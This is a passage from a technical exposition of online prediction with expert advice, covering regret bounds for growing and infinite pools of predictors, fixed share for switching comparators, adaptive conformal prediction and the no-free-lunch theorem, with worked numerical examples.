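Suppose the pool contains one method for every finite string of 0s and 1s, and each method forecasts the digits of its string in order and then 0 forever. An opponent who always picks the outcome to which the learner gave the lower probability keeps the learner's absolute loss at one half or more in every round. Yet after any number of rounds, some method in the pool has forecast every outcome correctly, so the learner's average regret against the best method so far never falls below one half, whichever rule it uses.

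Schurz answered that nobody can consider more than a finite number of methods, and that methods a learner can't access are irrelevant to what the learner should do. Sterkenburg replied in 2019 that the pool may be finite on any given day, but people keep proposing new methods, so the argument needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. A theorem about ten fixed predictors does not cover an eleventh that arrives in round 500. Restarting the rule at each arrival doesn't help if arrivals are frequent. With about ten predictors and a restart every ten rounds, the bound allows an excess error of 3.4 between restarts, which is 0.34 per round however long the game lasts.

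Schurz (2021), in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods*, extended the optimality theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided that the number of methods grows less than exponentially in time. The reason for the condition is visible in the bound for exponential weights. If K(*n*) is the number of predictors in the pool by round *n*, the bound on the average excess loss is of the order of √(ln K(*n*)/*n*), which tends to zero if

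ln K(*n*)/*n* → 0

A pool that gains ten predictors a day meets this condition, as does one that grows like *n*⁵, but a pool that doubles in every round does not. Some statements of the condition require only that K(*n*)/eⁿ tend to zero, which is too weak. A pool of 2ⁿ predictors meets this weaker condition, but it is large enough to cover every possible sequence of *n* yes-or-no outcomes, and every rule fails when the pool does that.

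The comparison with a new method must also begin when that method enters the pool. Otherwise, someone could add a method each day that matches all past outcomes because its designer already knew them. The pool would grow very slowly, but on an unpredictable sequence the learner's regret against the newest method over the whole past would be very large, and no rule could have prevented this.

Schurz's growth result answers Sterkenburg's objection for any realistic rate of invention. It does not refute Arnold, since no rule can be optimal among all conceivable methods in the sense that Schurz's theorem requires. But Arnold's defenders still have to explain why a forecaster should have to compete with methods that nobody has proposed. New methods raise a different problem for Schurz. He favours object-induction because it has the best record so far, but this is no argument against a method too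 new to have a record. The theorem limits only how far the learner can fall behind the new method while the new method builds a record.

The same paper also covers some infinite pools. Schurz groups methods whose forecasts have been equivalent so far, and proves optimality if the number of groups grows less than linearly in time. This limit is much stricter than the one for newcomers, but it can't be relaxed in general. Suppose that in every round the methods with no mistakes so far split, half forecasting 0 and half 1, while methods that first erred in the same round agree with each other from then on. After *n* rounds there are only *n* + 1 groups, one of which has a perfect record, but an opponent can still make the learner lose at least one half per round.

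Nelson Goodman raised an older puzzle in 1946 that also involves infinitely many methods. For every future date, there is a method that agrees with ordinary induction until that date and then forecasts the opposite, so today all these methods have the same record as ordinary induction. If there is one for each day, they form *n* + 1 groups after *n* days, which is too many for the result about groups. Schurz instead deals with Goodman's problem by extending the theorem to sequences of methods. A method that changes on a given date is such a sequence, with ordinary induction before the date and its opposite afterwards.

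### What weight to give a newcomer

When the pool grows, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each new predictor. Exponential weights shrink from the first round on, so a new predictor that entered with the initial weight of 1 would determine almost the entire forecast before it had predicted anything.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, solve this with a rule called GrowingHedge, which treats a new predictor as if it had made the learner's own forecasts in all earlier rounds. The new predictor's starting weight is e^(−ηL), where L is the learner's total loss so far. If η = 1/2 and L = 20, the new predictor starts with about 150 times the weight of a predictor whose total loss is 30, and about a seventh of the weight of one whose total loss is 16. After that, the rule updates its weight like any other predictor's.

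The trick works because a predictor that has copied the learner has a regret of exactly zero up to that point, so the usual bound applies to the period since it entered:

(learner's loss since P entered) − (P's loss since it entered) ≤ (ln K(T))/η

Here K(T) is the number of predictors that have entered by round T, which the learner need not know in advance. With squared loss on forecasts between 0 and 1, η can be 1/2. If one predictor enters each day, the regret against any of them after 1,000 days is at most 13.8. This bound averages 0.015 per day for a predictor that has been present for 900 days, but 0.28 per day for one that arrived 50 days ago, which is a weak guarantee.

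The learner can also multiply each new predictor's starting weight by a chosen factor. If the factor is one divided by the day of entry, the bound for a predictor that entered on day 10 falls to 8.7 and hardly rises afterwards, no matter how many others enter later. But this factor raises the bound for late entrants, to 17.7 for one that enters on day 900. Which schedule is better depends on whether good predictors come early or late. The learner has to guess this, but the bounds hold even if the guess is wrong.

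Mourtada and Maillard prove these bounds for losses with enough curvature, such as squared and logarithmic loss. They expect the bounds to extend to other bounded convex losses if the learning rate changes over time. When the number of rounds T and the final pool size K(T) are known in advance, this is easy to check by having absent predictors copy the learner. The proof for exponential weights then applies unchanged and gives a regret bound of √(T ln K(T)/2), again counted from entry.

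Earlier rules were less flexible than GrowingHedge. As Mourtada and Maillard recount, a 1999 rule by Györfi and colleagues adds predictors at exponentially increasing intervals and resets all the weights each time, which is too wasteful if newcomers arrive regularly. A 2011 rule by Shalizi and colleagues handles one newcomer at fixed intervals, but the user has to tune its parameters to the comparator. GrowingHedge needs no such tuning, and its computation per round is proportional to the number of predictors present.

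### The pool of all computable predictors

A learner might try to include every method anyone could ever use, instead of waiting for new ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed something close to this in 1964, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines how far it can succeed. The idea is to count only methods that a computer program can carry out. There are infinitely many programs, but each is a finite text, so in principle they can all go on one numbered list.

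If the list of predictors is infinite, their initial weights can't all be equal, but unequal weights can still add up to 1. For example, predictor number *i* could get the initial weight *w*(*i*) = 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). If the learner then updates by Bayes's rule, the earlier bound of −ln *w*(*i*) on its regret in logarithmic loss still holds for every predictor *i*. For predictor number 1,000, the bound is about 13.8, however many predictions the learner makes.

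This does not contradict Arnold, because the bound is different for each predictor and has no upper limit across the pool. There are 2ᵀ possible sequences of T yes-or-no outcomes. The weights add up to at most 1, so for at least one of these sequences, the predictors that forecast it perfectly have a combined weight of at most 2⁻ᵀ. The bound against any of them is then at least T ln 2, which is what a learner loses by forecasting 0.5 in every round. The learner catches up with any given predictor in the long run, but not with whichever predictor is best at the moment.

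More seriously, no program can compute the combined forecasts. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal inductive logic. Suppose there were such a program. A second program could run it in each round and output a digit to which the first program gave a probability of at most one half. These digits would form a computable sequence, so some predictor on the list would forecast it perfectly. But the combined predictor would have a logarithmic loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, in every round, so its regret would grow without limit, contradicting the constant bound. The program therefore cannot exist, and a learner that competes with all computable predictors is not itself computable.

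Solomonoff and Leonid Levin enlarged the pool in a way that avoids this problem for probabilities but not for the forecasts computed from them. They required only that a program approximate the probabilities from below, without ever indicating how close it has come, and they allowed the probabilities of the two possible next digits to add up to less than they should. The enlarged pool contains its own weighted mixtures. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows by another version of Putnam's argument that the ratio cannot be approximated from below. A program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right forecast, but the guesses need not improve at every step.

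A forecaster with a deadline has to stop at some guess. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, we cannot use the method. Sterkenburg concludes that a universal prediction method is impossible. Weakening the notion of computability further does not help, because the same arguments can be repeated at every higher level.

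Sterkenburg also considers dropping the requirement that the mixture be computable and claiming only that it is reliable. If some computable probability law generates the data, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. But an answer to Hume cannot rest on such an assumption about nature. It is much more plausible that forecasters are limited to what they can compute, and that limit excludes the universal learner.

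A learner can combine any list of predictors that a program can generate and run, but Putnam's construction yields a computable predictor that is missing from the list. Every pool that a learner can use is therefore incomplete, so being able to add predictors later matters more than starting with a huge pool.

### Choosing a loss

Which predictor is best also depends on how the learner measures error. Suppose it rains on days one, two and four but not on day three. Predictor A gives rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, so it is confident and right three times and then badly wrong. Predictor B gives 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7, so it is moderately right every day.

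| Total loss over four days | A | B | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.00 | 1.20 | A |
| Squared | 0.52 | 0.36 | B |
| Logarithmic | 1.52 | 1.43 | B |

Absolute loss counts an error of 0.7 as seven times as bad as an error of 0.1, and squared loss counts it as 49 times as bad. Under squared loss, A loses its lead after a single large miss. Exponential weights with η = 1 would give A 55% of the weight on the fifth day under absolute loss and 46% under squared loss.

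The learner must choose the loss before the game, because the weights depend on it and the guarantee covers only the loss used to calculate them. If the same four days repeated for 1,000 days, a learner with weights based on squared loss would soon rely almost entirely on B. Its total absolute loss would end up almost 50 higher than A's, although weights based on absolute loss would have kept its regret below 18.6. Squared and logarithmic loss have better regret bounds, but that is no reason to use them if the learner cares about absolute error.

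The right measure of error is determined by how costs depend on errors. If a grid operator pays the same price for every missing megawatt-hour, absolute loss fits. If large shortfalls are disproportionately expensive, squared loss is closer to the real cost. Logarithmic loss suits probability forecasts of rare events, where the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters. If the event happens, the squared losses of these two forecasts are 0.98 and 1.00, while the logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 9.2. Whether a loss rewards predictors for reporting what they believe is a separate consideration.

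The learner must also choose how to represent events as numbers. Ortner points out that when numbers stand for other things, their average may be meaningless. If 0 means sun, 0.5 means rain and 1 means snow, then averaging a forecast of sun with a forecast of snow gives rain, which neither predictor expected. Forecasting a separate probability for each kind of weather avoids this. Ortner notes that for more complicated events, finding a loss that reflects the natural distances between them is a separate problem. The theorems apply to any convex loss the learner supplies, so they don't show how to find a suitable one.

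### Losses that range up to B

The bounds for absolute loss so far assume that no loss exceeds 1. If losses can be as high as B, the learner can divide them all by B, use the same rule, and multiply the result by B again. This amounts to dividing the learning rate by B, and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ B√(T ln K/2)

If wind forecasts can be wrong by up to 100 megawatts, the regret with ten predictors over 1,000 hours is at most 3,393 megawatts in total, or 3.4 per hour. Under squared loss, an error of 100 becomes a loss of 10,000, and the bound of 2 ln K for errors up to 1 becomes 2 × 100² × ln K, or about 46,000. Doubling the largest possible error doubles the bound for absolute loss and quadruples the one for squared loss.

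No rule can avoid this dependence on B. If one of two predictors forecasts 0 and the other forecasts B, an opponent can pick whichever of 0 and B is farther from the learner's forecast as the outcome. The learner then loses at least B/2, while one of the predictors loses nothing. Without a ceiling on the losses, one round could outweigh all earlier rounds, so no bound could hold. Even with a ceiling, a single loss of size B may be more than the learner can tolerate.

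A learner that misjudges B still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. With a learning rate η and losses that actually range up to B, the regret bound is (ln K)/η + ηTB²/8. If B is 100 but the learner sets η for a ceiling of 1,000, it reacts too slowly, and the bound rises from 3,393 to about 17,100. Setting η for a ceiling of 10 makes it react too strongly and raises the bound by the same amount.

Some rules adapt to the actual size of the losses. Ortner describes Prod, by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, which multiplies a predictor's weight by 1 − η × loss in each round. With a suitable η, its regret is at most the larger of 2√(Q ln K) and 4B ln K, where Q is the sum of the squares of the best predictor's losses. If the best wind forecaster is typically wrong by 5 megawatts, Q is about 25,000 after 1,000 hours, and the bound is 921 instead of 3,393. Variants of Prod don't require Q and B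 in advance. AdaHedge and FlipFlop also work when the range is unknown, because their weights stay the same if all losses are multiplied by a constant.

Dividing each round's losses by the largest loss in that round changes what the learner minimises. Suppose predictor A loses 1 and predictor B loses 2 in each of nine rounds, and in the tenth A loses 100 and B loses 10. A's total loss is 109 and B's is 28. After each round is rescaled, A's total is 5.5 and B's is 9.1, so the learner would favour A even though its original total loss is almost four times B's.

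## Allowing for a best predictor that changes

So far, the comparator has been the single predictor with the lowest total loss over the whole game. This is a weak standard if different predictors do well at different times. Suppose one predictor is always right for 500 rounds and always wrong for the next 500, while a second does the reverse. Each makes 500 errors, so a learner who forecasts 0.5 in every round has zero regret. But someone who followed the first predictor and switched to the second after round 500 would have made no errors. Ortner notes that regret can become practically vacuous in changing environments if no single predictor does well over the whole period.

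### A leader that turns bad

A learner who has followed the records correctly can also fail in a way that the standard doesn't show. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds of yes-or-no forecasts, predictor A is right in the first 900 rounds and wrong in the last 100, while predictor B is wrong in every tenth round. Both make 100 errors. The learner uses exponential weights with the best learning rate for two predictors and 1,000 rounds, η = √(8 ln 2/1,000) = 0.0745.

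In each round, the learner's absolute loss equals the share of the weight on predictors that err. When A leads B by *d* errors, B's share is

s(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(η*d*))

During the first 900 rounds, the learner incurs a loss only in the 90 rounds in which B errs. A's lead in those rounds is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 89, so the learner's total loss is s(0) + s(1) + ... + s(89), or about 9.5.

In the last 100 rounds, A always errs. B also errs in 10 of them, so the learner loses 10 in those rounds whatever its weights. In each of the other 90, the learner loses A's share, 1 − s(*d*), as A's lead *d* shrinks from 90 to 1. These losses add up to 90 − [s(1) + ... + s(90)], or about 81. The learner therefore loses about 91 in the last 100 rounds, while B loses 10.

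Over the whole game, nearly all the terms cancel:

L = 100 + s(0) − s(90) ≈ 100.5

The regret is about 0.5, far below the bound of 18.6. By the usual standard the learner did almost perfectly, but for most of the last 100 rounds it followed A, which was wrong in every one of them. Fifty rounds after A started getting everything wrong, it still had 97% of the weight, because its lead had fallen only from 90 to 45. The other predictor caught up only in the last round.

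A higher learning rate does not help, because 100 + s(0) − s(90) lies between 100 and 100.5 for every η. The weights depend only on total losses, and A's total stays lower until the end. The calculation is the same whether A fails because conditions changed or because it started predicting badly on purpose.

### Comparing the learner with sequences of predictors

The remedy is to compare the learner with a stricter standard than a single predictor. The comparator can be a sequence that has one predictor for each round and switches predictors at most *k* times. In the example, the best sequence with one switch follows A for 900 rounds and then B, and has a total loss of only 10.

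Every such sequence yields a forecast in every round, so the learner can treat it as a predictor and apply exponential weights to the enlarged pool. To find the bound, we only have to count the sequences. A sequence with *j* switches can place them in any of the T − 1 gaps between rounds. It starts with one of K predictors and has K − 1 choices at each switch. The number of sequences with at most *k* switches is therefore

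N = sum over *j* from 0 to *k* of C(T − 1, *j*) × K(K − 1)^*j*

where C(T − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* gaps out of T − 1. The regret against the best of these sequences is at most √(T ln N/2).

With two predictors, 1,000 rounds and at most one switch, there are 2 sequences that never switch and 1,998 that switch once, so N = 2,000 and the regret bound is 61.6. The best sequence loses 10, so the learner's total loss is at most 71.6. Weighting only A and B guaranteed a loss of at most 118.6, and the actual loss was 100.5.

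With ten predictors and at most five switches in 1,000 rounds, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of predictors. The regret bound is still only 147, but nobody can store a weight for every sequence.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a rule that keeps one weight per predictor. Their fixed-share algorithm adds one step to exponential weights:

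1. After each outcome, update the weights as usual and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
2. Take a fraction α of each predictor's weight and divide it equally among the other predictors.

This works because sequences that currently follow the same predictor make the same forecast and can continue in the same ways. The learner needs only their combined weight, which is the weight of that predictor. Fixed share therefore produces the same forecasts as exponential weights over all possible sequences, if a sequence with *k* switches starts with the weight

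*w* = (1/K) × (α/(K − 1))^*k* × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − *k*)

The bound for unequal initial weights, ln(1/*w*)/η + ηT/8, then applies. If the learner sets α = *k*/(T − 1) and chooses the best η for that α, the regret is at most √(T ln(1/*w*)/2).

For one switch in the example, α is about 0.001, η is 0.26 and the bound is 65.6, only 4 more than the bound from listing all 2,000 sequences. The actual loss is much lower, about 30. Roughly 6 of this comes from the first 900 rounds and 24 from the last 100, including the 10 from rounds in which both predictors err. Sharing keeps B's weight above 3% during the long run in which A does well, so B's weight passes A's within 14 rounds of A's first error.

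*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) adopts fixed share because, under ordinary exponential weights, a predictor with a poor early record cannot recover meaningful weight even if it later becomes the best. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used fixed share to combine forecasts of how many hard drives would fail. The combined forecast beat the best single forecaster with every sharing fraction of at least 1/T, by 394 to 420 units of logarithmic loss on quarterly data and by 518 to 527 on yearly data. Some of that margin may come from averaging the forecasts, which can reduce logarithmic loss even if the best forecaster never changes.

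The learner has to choose α without knowing how many times the best sequence of predictors will switch. If it guesses wrong, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. Suppose the learner in the two-predictor example prepares for one switch. If the best sequence has none, the bound against the best single predictor is 39.2 instead of 18.6. If it has ten, the bound is 302, whereas the right settings would have given 168.

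### Regret on every interval

Measuring regret separately on every interval of consecutive rounds also exposes the failure in the example. Interval regret is the learner's loss on an interval minus the loss of the best predictor on that interval. Over the last 100 rounds, it is about 81 for exponential weights and about 14 for fixed share.

Fixed share limits interval regret because the second step keeps every predictor's weight at α/(K − 1) or more. Whenever an interval begins, the predictor that will do best on it has at least that much weight, so the proof for exponential weights can start again from there. On an interval of *n* rounds, the regret is at most

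[ln((K − 1)/α) + (*n* − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + η*n*/8

With the settings for one switch, this bound is 30.0 for the last 100 rounds of the example. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (Aberlé, Quinn and Saday, 2026) gives a version that is better when the best predictor on the interval rarely errs. With η = 1 and α = 0.001, it limits the learner's loss in those 100 rounds to 28.0, and therefore its regret to 18.0. But this version multiplies the best predictor's own loss by 1.58, so it is a poor guarantee when even the best predictor errs often.

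A bound on interval regret also bounds regret against switching sequences. A sequence with *k* switches consists of *k* + 1 intervals with one predictor each, so the learner's regret against it is the sum of its regrets on those intervals. Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, prove that for a pool of predictors, competing with arbitrary changing comparators is equivalent to having low regret on every interval. Their rule, AdaNormalHedge.TV, achieves both without needing to have the number of switches set in advance, and its bound is comparable to that of fixed share with the best settings.

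The equivalence does not extend to every kind of decision. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) construct problems in which the learner chooses a point in a ball rather than weights for a list of predictors. In these problems, a learner can have the best possible regret on every interval and still fall much further behind a gradually moving comparator than necessary.

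A learner who cares mainly about short intervals can tune fixed share for them. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) derives a regret bound of √(*n* ln(eK*n*)/2) on every interval of up to *n* rounds. For two predictors and intervals of up to 100 rounds, the bound is 17.7. But this tuning makes the weights react so strongly that the bound against the best single predictor over all 1,000 rounds rises from 18.6 to about 100.

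Other methods cover both short and long intervals by running many copies of a basic rule, each started at a different time, and combining their forecasts. The first such bounds were the same for intervals of every length. According to *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020), they were too loose to guarantee anything for intervals of about √T rounds. Later methods reduced the bound to the order of √(*n* ln T) on an interval of *n* rounds.

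Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Online Convex Optimisation*, removed the factor ln T for switching sequences, though not for each interval taken separately. Their algorithm, RESET, restarts one copy of a basic rule every round, another every 2 rounds, another every 4, and so on. Up to a constant factor, it does as well as a learner who knew every switching time in advance and restarted at each one. But the constant is large. With exponential weights as the basic rule and a switch after round 900, the proof gives a bound of about 629. That is worse than the loss of 500 from forecasting 0.5 in every round, so the result is useful only for much longer games.

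### What each switch costs

The guarantee gets weaker as the comparator is allowed more switches. The table gives regret bounds for two predictors and 1,000 rounds, with the settings for each number of switches.

| Switches allowed | Listing all sequences | Fixed share | Fixed share, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 165 | 168 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 402 | 404 | 0.40 |
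| 200 | 499 | 500 | 0.50 |

With 200 switches, or one every five rounds, the guarantee is no better than what a learner gets by always forecasting 0.5. A longer game doesn't help if the number of switches *k* stays a constant fraction of the number of rounds T, because the logarithm of the number of sequences then grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. With one switch every ten rounds, the permitted excess stays at about 0.40 per round however long the game lasts.

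No rule can avoid this. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) gives a short argument. If the game is divided into *k* + 1 blocks of equal length with random losses, some choice in each block will do better than average by chance, by an amount of the order of √(T/*k*), so a comparator that switches between blocks gains about √(*k*T) in total. With no limit on switching, the standard is as hopeless as competing with every finite string of 0s and 1s, because switching between "always 0" and "always 1" can produce any such string.

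The regret bound is higher still for a learner who sees only the forecast of the source it consults. For this case, Ortner reports a regret of order √(*k*KT ln(KT)) for Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 that needs to know *k*.

Switching adds less to the regret bound if the same few predictors keep taking turns, as when one weather model is best in summer and another in winter, because the learner has to identify those predictors only once. For 1,000 predictors, 1,000 rounds and 20 switches, the logarithm of the number of sequences is about 241 if any predictor may follow any other, but 109 if only two predictors take turns. Under logarithmic loss, these numbers are the regret bounds for a learner who lists the sequences. Bousquet and Warmuth published an algorithm in 2002 that comes close to the lower figure without listing them. Its sharing step gives more weight to predictors that had high weights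 in the past, so a former leader recovers quickly. But if the learner chooses from a continuous range of options instead of a finite list, Assos and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can match the corresponding bound, provided that a conjecture about finding hidden structure in random hypergraphs is true.

The kinds of cases that arise can also change while the right answers stay the same. Aberlé and colleagues compare this with a situation in which the answers change too. Suppose there are 50 kinds of cases, each with a correct yes-or-no answer, and ten periods with a different mix of cases in each. If the answers can change from period to period and the game is long enough, an opponent can force any learner to make at least 158 mistakes on average. If the answers stay the same, a learner who remembers them makes at most 50 mistakes, however often the mix changes. The extra regret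 from switching arises when the best predictor changes, so a learner can avoid it if the pool contains a predictor that can handle all the periods.

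## Reading the guarantee: an average, relative to the pool

For ten predictors, 1,000 rounds and any convex loss between 0 and 1, exponential weights guarantees that the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best predictor in the pool by at most 33.9 on every sequence of outcomes. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem on a quick reading, because it limits only the total loss over all rounds, and only relative to the best predictor in the pool.

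The bound limits the learner's total regret over all rounds, not its loss in any particular round. A regret of 33.9 allows 33 rounds in which the learner is completely wrong and the best predictor completely right, and those rounds can come at any time. There can be even more of them if the learner beats that predictor in other rounds. Even after 1,000 rounds with hardly any regret, the learner's loss in round 1,001 can be anything from 0 to 1.

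The bound is also relative to the pool. If the best predictor's average loss is 0.05, the learner's is at most 0.084. If the best predictor's is 0.48, the learner's may be as high as 0.514, which is worse than forecasting 0.5 every time. Adding a predictor that always forecasts 0.5 to the pool limits the learner's average absolute loss to about 0.535 on every sequence. Any tighter limit depends on how well the pool did, which the learner finds out only afterwards.

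If a learner randomises between yes and no, the bound limits only the expected number of errors, and the actual number also depends on luck. The probability that luck adds more than √(T ln 20/2) errors is at most 5%, by a standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities. Over 1,000 rounds that is 38.7 errors, so the learner can be 95% sure only that its regret is at most 72.6. A learner who issues the weighted average itself doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't randomise.

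### How many rounds the bound needs

The average excess loss that the bound allows is √(ln K/(2T)). To bring it down to 0.01, the game must last at least

T = ln K/(2 × 0.01²)

rounds, which is 11,513 for ten predictors. With one forecast a day, that takes more than 31 years. Halving the permitted excess quadruples the number of rounds, whereas going from ten predictors to a thousand only triples it. Other rules and losses need very different numbers of rounds:

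| Rule, with ten predictors | Loss | Rounds until the average excess is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, T known | bounded, convex | 11,513 |
| Exponential weights, T unknown | bounded, convex | 23,026 |
| Attractivity weighting | bounded, convex | 100,000 |
| Exponential weights, η = 1/2 | squared | 461 |
| Bayesian updating | logarithmic | 231 |

In a short game, the bound may guarantee nothing useful. A learner who always forecasts 0.5 has an average regret of at most 0.5 in absolute loss without looking at any records, and the bound for exponential weights with ten predictors doesn't improve on that until the game lasts five rounds. If the best predictor's average loss is 0.4, the game must last 116 rounds before the bound guarantees that the learner does better than "always 0.5", though the learner may do so sooner.

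### Ninety per cent coverage on average

The difference between an average and a single case is easiest to see in conformal prediction, which also has a distribution-free guarantee. It turns any model's forecasts into sets, or ranges of values, that should contain the outcome with a chosen frequency, say 90%, called the coverage. The ordinary method uses the model's past errors to find the smallest width that would have covered about 90% of past outcomes. Its guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, so it no longer applies if conditions change.

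Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this requirement by adjusting the width after every outcome. Their method keeps a working error rate αₜ, which starts at 0.1, and updates it by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next set narrower. The two movements balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

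The guarantee follows from two extreme cases. If the working rate αₜ falls below 0, the method outputs the whole range of values, which can't miss, so the rate rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, it outputs the empty set, which always misses, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change is γ times the difference between the intended and actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. After T days, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), or 181/T, whatever the data.

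Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. They show four on which a version with a fixed error rate clearly failed. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed version failed to maintain its coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. The theorem alone guarantees much less. It allows a miss rate of 28% over the first 1,000 days, and it guarantees a rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 trading days, or more than 70 years.

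A much simpler rule has a stronger guarantee. On nine days out of ten it outputs the whole range, and on the tenth it outputs the empty set. Its share of misses differs from 10% by at most 0.9/T, a bound about 200 times tighter than the adaptive method's. But the user learns nothing about any day's outcome, because the set is certain to contain it on nine days and certain to miss it on the tenth. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out more generally in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that the right long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time or informative sets.

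The guarantee for the adaptive method depends on the same two useless sets, because they keep the working rate within its limits. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets are built so that they respond faster to new conditions, but its long-run guarantee is the same. The proof uses only the record of hits and misses, so the guarantee holds whether the underlying model is good or bad.

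Low regret doesn't ensure the right coverage either. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, discuss an example in which the loss is 0.9 for each unit an interval is too narrow and 0.1 for each unit it is too wide. Suppose the outcome always lies the same distance S from the forecast, and on day *t* the learner extends its interval by S + 1/√*t* in each direction. Its total regret against the best fixed width is at most 0.2√T, or 6.3 after 1,000 days, so its average regret tends to zero. Yet the interval contains the outcome every day, so coverage is 100% instead of 90%. Liu and colleagues prove that keeping a stricter kind of regret low, one that replaces each loss with a straight-line approximation, does control coverage.

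Forcing average coverage to stay close to its target can make individual forecasts worse. When conditions are stable, someone who knew exactly which interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome would still see the number of misses vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 9.5 over 1,000 days. A method that has to keep the count closer to 100 must sometimes depart from the correct interval to offset earlier luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that if average coverage after T rounds may deviate from its target by order 1/√T or more, a method can meet the requirement and still do as well on stable data, up to a constant factor, as ordinary conformal prediction. If the allowed deviation shrinks faster than 1/√T, coverage errors in individual rounds must be larger. The adaptive method with a fixed γ satisfies a requirement of order 1/T, so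 its coverage keeps fluctuating even when conditions are stable.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) concludes that guarantees for each step are impossible on arbitrary sequences, which is why researchers in this area aim for average guarantees instead. Stronger results require assumptions about the data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over short periods if the probability of coverage varies smoothly with the working rate. Liang and colleagues bound the total error in round-by-round coverage for data that are independent but whose distribution may drift.

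### The no-free-lunch theorem

A regret bound compares the learner and the predictors on the same sequence of outcomes. David Wolpert published a theorem in 1996 that instead compares methods by their average loss over all possible sequences, and shows that these averages are equal. In the version relevant here, each outcome is 0 or 1, the loss is absolute, no method can see the future, and all sequences are equally probable. Every method then has an expected loss of one half per round. This is because the next outcome is 1 with probability one half, whatever came before, so a forecast of *p* loses *p* or 1 − *p* with equal probability, which averages to one half.

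This seems to contradict a result in Schurz and Thorn's *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2017). They prove that attractivity weighting dominates many other methods, including every method that forecasts from past events alone. In the long run, it never does worse than such a method, and on some sequences it does better, so its average should be higher.

A three-round game shows how the two results are compatible. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of three breakfasts, and 128 deterministic methods for guessing yes or no from the days before. Every method makes no errors on one sequence, one error on three sequences, two errors on another three and three errors on the last. For any given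 method, each pattern of hits and misses occurs on exactly one sequence, which we can construct by choosing each outcome to make the method's guess right or wrong as the pattern requires.

If forecasts can be any number between 0 and 1, the averages are still equal but the spread of losses can differ. In the next table, majority induction forecasts whichever outcome has been more common so far, and majority anti-induction forecasts the opposite. Both forecast 0.5 in a tie. The learner applies exponential weights with η = 1 to these two predictors. Each row covers a sequence and its mirror image.

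| Outcomes | Majority induction | Majority anti-induction | Always 0.5 | Learner | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 or 000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| 110 or 001 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| 101 or 010 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 or 011 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Average total loss | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Both theorems hold here. All four methods have the same average loss, and the learner's regret stays below its bound of 1.07 on every sequence. The learner's highest loss is 1.73, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 for the two predictors. But the learner also misses most of what majority induction gains on 111 and 000.

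Whether the averages are equal depends on the prior and the loss. Suppose each number of 1s, from zero to three, is equally probable. The sequences 000 and 111 then each have probability 1/4, and the other six each have 1/12. Majority induction has an expected loss of 1.17, the learner 1.42, "always 0.5" 1.50 and majority anti-induction 1.83. With squared loss, the averages differ even if all sequences are equally probable, because "always 0.5" loses 0.25 per round and any other forecast loses more on average.

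### Schurz and Thorn's answer

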